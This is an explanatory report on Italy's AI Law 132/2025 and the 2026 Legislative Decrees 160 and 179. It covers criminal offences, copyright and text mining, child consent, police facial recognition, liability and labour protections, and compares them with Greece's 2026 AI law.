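Suppose a caller clones a young woman's voice, uses it to tell her father she has had an accident, and persuades him to transfer €5,000. Because the father trusted the voice, a prosecutor could well argue that AI was an insidious means. That would be an ordinary aggravating circumstance, which raises a sentence by up to a third. Basic fraud in Italy carries six months to three years in prison and a small fine. With the increase, a judge who would have given eighteen months could give up to twenty-four, and the maximum would rise from three years to four, leaving aside other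 aggravating circumstances. A fraudster who only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter would probably not face the increase.

The law sets specific, higher penalties for three offences when they are committed using AI. Deceiving people into not exercising a political right, such as voting, or into exercising it against their will, carries two to six years in prison. Spreading false information to move the price of unlisted securities carries two to seven years under the civil code. Manipulating regulated financial markets carries two to seven years and a fine of €25,000 to €6 million.

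Some news reports in September 2025 added identity theft to this list, but Article 26 has no special penalty for it. The general aggravating circumstance can apply to impersonation, as it can to fraud, but a prosecutor would have to prove one of its three conditions.

### Copyright and text mining

Article 25 adds the word "human" to the definition of works that copyright protects. A work made with the help of AI still qualifies if it results from the author's own intellectual effort. The law does not specify how much effort is enough. A novelist who uses AI to edit a draft has a stronger claim to copyright than someone who publishes the output of a single prompt.

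The article's other half concerns text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, which developers use to train AI. The new Article 70-septies of the copyright law lets users mine material they have lawful access to, in line with two exceptions that Italy already had. Several press reports wrongly claimed that the law allows mining only for works without copyright or for scientific research.

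Article 70-ter, the first of these exceptions, lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research. Article 70-quater lets anyone, including commercial companies, mine copyrighted works unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to do so. An AI company can therefore train on a copyrighted news article that it can lawfully read, provided the publisher has not opted out. The press reports did not mention Article 70-quater.

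Article 26 of Law 132/2025 makes it a criminal offence for a developer to ignore an opt-out. The offence covers any mining in breach of either exception, whether or not the offender used AI. The penalty in the existing copyright law is a fine of €51 to €2,065, which is unlikely to trouble a large developer. The Senate rejected a motion asking the government to work on tracing AI training sources and paying authors.

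### Children under 14

Article 4(4) requires a parent's or guardian's consent for "access to AI technologies" by children under 14 and for the data processing that follows. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing of their own data if the information they receive is easy to find and understand.

Italy had already set 14 as the age at which a child can agree alone to the use of personal data by online services. It did so in 2018 under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which sets a default of 16 and lets states go as low as 13. So even before Law 132/2025, a chatbot company that relied on consent to process a 12-year-old's data in Italy needed a parent's agreement.

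The word "access" may make the rule broader than the existing age of consent, which matters only where a service relies on consent to process personal data. Article 4(4) covers use of the technology itself, so it could apply to a program that collects no personal data. The Senate's version of March 2025 required consent only for access. The Chamber added the reference to data processing and the GDPR, which made the clause look more like the existing rule but kept the consent requirement for access.

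The law does not define "access" or "AI technology", so it is unclear whether a parent must approve a child's use of a search engine with AI summaries or a phone keyboard that predicts words. Article 4(4) requires no age check, prescribes no way of recording consent and sets no penalty. A company that unlawfully processes a child's data can still face a GDPR fine, but the rule has no visible means of enforcement when access involves no data processing.

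### How much substance?

Much of the opposition's case in September 2025 was that the bill had little substance. Luigi Spagnolli, who had called it bureaucratic homework, complained that it offered almost nothing on copyright, workers' training or the cost of bringing AI into local government. Lombardo argued that companies were waiting for implementing decrees, and that if parliament needed two years to settle the principles, it was hard to see when the decrees would come. Deputati PD's *DDL sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing by the Democratic Party's deputies after the Chamber approved the bill by 136 votes to 94, had already warned that the law risked being out of date from the start.

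Two scholars of EU law, who unlike the senators had no votes to justify, reached similar conclusions. Agrati described the bill as very slim, with little technical and operational detail, and mainly a set of principles that restate parts of the AI Act. Burelli, writing before the Senate amended the bill, considered the parts examined superfluous and mainly political in purpose. Their criticism carries more weight than the senators', but it concerns the bill's relationship to EU law and barely addresses the deepfake offence.

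The government waived its right of reply at the end of the general debate. Its main answer is Butti's argument that the AI Act covers only part of the subject. Agrati and Burelli would dispute that for the sector rules, because the Act also applies to AI in hospitals and courts. Agrati also fears that Italian officials will apply the national text first, even where it conflicts with the EU text. Baldini (2025) partly supports Butti, describing the Act's approach to the use of AI as "selective harmonisation" that leaves states some autonomy, but also finds tension between national rules on use and EU law.

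Butti's argument is strongest for the criminal offences and the rules on which court hears a case, where Italian law would have had a gap without national legislation. It is weaker for the general principles, many of which are already in the AI Act or the GDPR. The law identifies police use of AI and the training of models as subjects for national rules but did not itself supply those rules.

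## The decrees of 2026 and the laws other member states passed later

On 10 June 2026, almost nine months after the Senate passed Law 132/2025, Italy's cabinet gave preliminary approval to two legislative decrees on AI. Alfredo Mantovano, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, announced them after the meeting. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's news agency report *AI* quotes him as saying that the decrees, "together with" Law 132, made Italy the first nation with an organic national framework on AI.

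In September 2025, lawyers had described Law 132 alone as organic. Mantovano credited the law and the decrees together with giving Italy an organic framework. If Italy needed the decrees for that, it did not have an organic framework when Law 132 came into force. But he may have meant only that the decrees completed a framework that was already organic, and a remark to the press is weak evidence on a point of law.

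Still, his version changes the relevant date. Euronews' *Italia aprueba nuevas normas nacionales sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) noted that in June the decrees were drafts and had yet to go to parliament, the regions and the relevant authorities. The second decree came into force on 23 October 2026, more than a year after Law 132.

Together, the decrees are also much longer than the law, which has 28 articles. Legislative Decree 160 has 22, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, and Legislative Decree 179 has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). The number of articles is a crude measure of length, but the comparison is roughly right here.

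### Decree 160: police and facial recognition

Parliament received the draft of Decree 160 on 24 June (Camera dei Deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026), and the cabinet gave its final approval on 4 August. The decree is dated 9 September and took effect on 30 September.

Its first part deals with policing. The AI Act bans police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric features. A few exceptions apply, but only in states whose own law provides for them. Italy has now chosen to allow the practice under these exceptions.

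Police need authorisation to use real-time identification. It must come from a judicial authority, which in Italy can be a prosecutor or a judge. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026), police may use real-time identification to locate people suspected of certain offences listed in EU law, or to confirm their identity, if there is sufficient evidence against them. Police may also use it in some cases to search for fugitives.

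Separate rules cover places and events with particular public-order needs, where the authorities can link images of people's faces to the identity data from their tickets. They may run facial recognition on the images only after someone has committed an offence, and the system must delete the data automatically after seven days. If the rules covered a football match, a spectator with a named ticket could have their face stored with their name for a week without being suspected of anything.

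The decree also prohibits building biometric databases by indiscriminately collecting data from the web. This adds little, since the AI Act already bans scraping facial images for this purpose.

Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, criticised the June draft, arguing that illegal surveillance already goes unpunished in Italy and that advanced tools without effective judicial control could become a cage for fundamental rights "clothed in legality". The final decree requires authorisation for real-time identification, so the strength of the objection now depends on how closely prosecutors and judges examine the requests. Padella accepted that Italy had "moved first in Europe" in naming its supervisory authorities and setting rules on work and training, but Denmark had named its authorities a year earlier.

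The decree also added facial recognition to the rules of criminal procedure. Until then, the courts had few rules on AI beyond the short article on judges in Law 132. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* found that, as of June 2026, Italy had no single comprehensive framework for AI in criminal proceedings.

### A crime of running unsafe AI

Parliament had told the government to create offences for people who endanger life or the state by leaving out safety measures. The resulting Article 437-bis of the criminal code covers failing to adopt the required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems, and unlawfully altering such systems. The offences carry prison terms, which are listed in NT+ Diritto.

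| Conduct | Danger to life or safety | Danger to the security of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to adopt safety or oversight measures | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Unlawfully altering a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The offence does not require anyone to be hurt. For example, a manager at a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first might remove the nurse who is supposed to check its rankings. If that endangers patients, the manager may have committed the offence even if they all recover.

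The offence does not always require intent. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the June draft also punished gross negligence. In September, Rinaldini (2026) listed a negligent form of the offence in *Intelligenza artificiale*.

Article 437-bis took effect in September 2026, more than a year before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026) lists those duties among the postponed rules. If the "required" measures are those of the AI Act, prosecutors may have little use for the provision in the first row of the table before December 2027, unless the decree's transitional rules provide otherwise. The ban on altering a system is easier to apply now because it does not depend on a missing safeguard.

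### When the company is liable too

Italian law can hold a company responsible for certain crimes that its people commit. Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 lists those crimes, and Decree 160 added the safety offence in Article 437-bis and the deepfake offence to that list, in a new Article 25-vicies.

Mingo explains in *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* that a company can be liable only if a manager or subordinate committed one of the two crimes in its interest or to its advantage. A breach of the AI Act or an isolated error by an algorithm is not enough. For the safety offence, the advantage might be money saved on controls and staff, or an earlier launch. For deepfakes, it might be lower production costs. An advertising agency would be a clear candidate for liability if an employee cloned an actor's voice without consent to avoid paying a fee, and the actor suffered harm. Hiring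 an outside supplier does not automatically protect the company that commissioned the work.

This partly meets Senator Unterberger's 2025 request that platform operators be criminally liable for deepfakes. But it applies only when someone inside the company commits the crime, so it does not make a platform responsible for whatever its users upload.

Industry complained about the accumulation of risks. Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* reported the final approval with a warning that Rome's "overregulation" could scare companies away, and described the package as a distinctly Italian layer on top of the EU rules. Industry observers told the outlet that the package could change the legal risk of developing or using high-risk AI in Italy. Meta sent the Chamber of Deputies a list of problems and recommendations, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act* (2026).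 The company first endorsed the decree's aim of effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, and left open whether it counts as a provider, deployer or end user of high-risk systems at all.

The government had defended the package in June in very general terms. *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026) described AI as a resource only if an ethical and humanistic vision governs it. This does not address a company's concern about prison sentences for its engineers. A better answer is that parliament had ordered the government to write such offences, so the argument over whether to have them should have taken place in 2025. That defence is weaker for the negligent form of the offence, because parliament's instruction let the government decide how much carelessness to punish.

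### Suing for damage

Before the decree, someone injured by an AI system in Italy generally had to rely on Article 2043 of the civil code and prove wrongful conduct, damage and the causal link between them. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026) pointed out how hard that could be with an opaque model. Scholars had suggested applying the stricter rules on dangerous activities or on things in a person's custody, but they had not agreed on an approach. Italian courts had not yet ruled on such a claim.

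Decree 160 now lets an injured person ask the judge to order access to technical documents, including those on risk management and human oversight. If the other side ignores the order, the judge may take that into account when deciding whether the alleged facts are proven. Once there is a breach and damage, the court presumes the causal link. The injured person can also sue in a court near home and bring the claim directly against the insurer.

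The presumption is probably the most useful protection for a patient in the hospital example. The patient could use staff rotas and records to show that nobody checked the ranking, but showing that a check would have changed the outcome might require expert evidence on how the model ranked that patient, which few people could afford. The patient still has to prove the breach, so the right to see documents is nearly as important.

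These rules are a stronger example of national lawmaking than most of Law 132 because they give individuals a practical remedy that has no equivalent in the AI Act.

### Decree 179: powers, penalties and work

Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 set out the powers that Law 132 had left open. The government met its twelve-month deadline under Article 24, which ended on 10 October.

Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* describes the decree as providing the national institutions, inspections and penalties needed to apply the AI Act. The decree leaves the tasks of AgID, ACN and the three financial regulators largely as Law 132 set them.

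Law 132 only preserved the existing powers of the Garante, the data protection authority, but the decree expands its role by putting it in charge of high-risk AI in biometrics, emotion recognition and justice. This partly answers the senators who objected to government agencies as supervisors, because the Garante is independent of the government and these are among the uses where a supervisor might have to confront the state.

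The decree also sets up penalties and regulatory sandboxes. The AI Act caps the fines, and Fabi puts the cap at 7% of a company's turnover for the most serious breaches. Denmark's penalties for breaking the AI Act's bans took effect almost fifteen months before the decree did.

But Decree 179 is more than an implementing law. According to Zazoom, its subjects include education, training, business, justice, the professions, privacy and workplace safety. The June press release had said that training makes the national AI strategy possible.

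The changes for employees may be the most tangible. In November 2026, NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* reported that employers must tell workers about systems that affect decisions concerning them, that employees can ask how much AI influenced a decision, and that sanctions based on unlawful use of AI are void. These rules very probably come from Decree 179, which contains new labour-law protections. They go well beyond Article 11 of Law 132, which referred employers to an older duty about fully automated systems. If a manager disciplines a warehouse worker based on a scoring program's output, the worker could now challenge the sanction itself.

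### What is still missing

The Article 16 delegation, on the training of AI, had the same October deadline and is the hardest to assess. Decree 179 extends trade-secret protection to the components of AI training. The government may have intended this to fulfil Article 16, since Italian trade-secret law already provides for injunctions and damages. However, Studio Cataldi presents the decree as an exercise of the Article 24 delegation.

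Trade secrecy protects a developer whose rival copies a confidential dataset, but not a novelist whose published books are in that dataset, because a published book is not a secret.

The two shorter deadlines in the Gazzetta Ufficiale text fell in early 2026. The labour minister's 90 days for the observatory on AI at work ended in early January, and the health minister's 120 days for the research-data rules ended in early February. Whether either minister met the deadline is unverified.

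It is also unverified whether prosecutors have brought a case under the deepfake offence or whether any authority has enforced the parental-consent rule for children under 14, the law's two best-known provisions. The addition of deepfakes to the list of company crimes shows that the government still considered the offence useful in 2026, but it does not show that anyone has been convicted.

### Greece's second AI law

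Greece passed a new AI law before either Italian decree took effect. PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026), published in July, summarises Law 5321/2026. Under the law, the data protection authority is the main market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, and the telecommunications and post commission is the notifying authority. Greece had still not designated these authorities in May. The two will jointly supervise a regulatory sandbox. Developers with written permission can also test systems in real conditions outside the sandbox.

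The authorities can issue warnings, reprimands, compliance orders and fines. They must publish their sanctions and the offender's identity on their websites, and can charge an organisation for the cost of an investigation that finds a breach. Companies can challenge the decisions before Greece's highest administrative court.

The AI Act requires most of this of every member state, but two provisions go further. The first creates a central register of AI in the public sector. Under the 2022 law, each public body kept its own register. Each body must now declare every system it intends to use, along with the system's purpose, technical characteristics, data and a risk assessment. Bodies that already use AI have until 31 December 2026 to declare it.

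The second is a ban on removing the labels that identify AI-generated or altered content, including deepfakes. Offenders risk prison as well as a fine, and PwC mentions no need to prove harm under the Greek rule. The Italian offence instead covers sharing a deepfake, and prosecutors must show that this harmed the person depicted. It applies even if the deepfake never had a label.

Law 5321/2026 is best described as an implementing law with some additions. PwC lists no rules in it for doctors, judges or the professions, so on that evidence it is not a cross-sector AI law like Italy's. But if Italy can count its decrees together with Law 132, as Mantovano does, Greece can count its 2026 law together with whatever remains of the 2022 chapter, with its duties for employers and public bodies. Greece would then have had authorities, penalties and rules for several kinds of user by July 2026, while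 Italy was still waiting for its decrees.

Germany, Spain and Poland had bills under discussion in September 2025, but their progress by December 2026 is unverified, as is the position in Hungary, Ireland and Finland. Any of the six may have passed an implementing law in the meantime. That would not affect a claim that Italy was first in September 2025, but it would matter to a claim dated from October 2026, when the Italian framework was completed.
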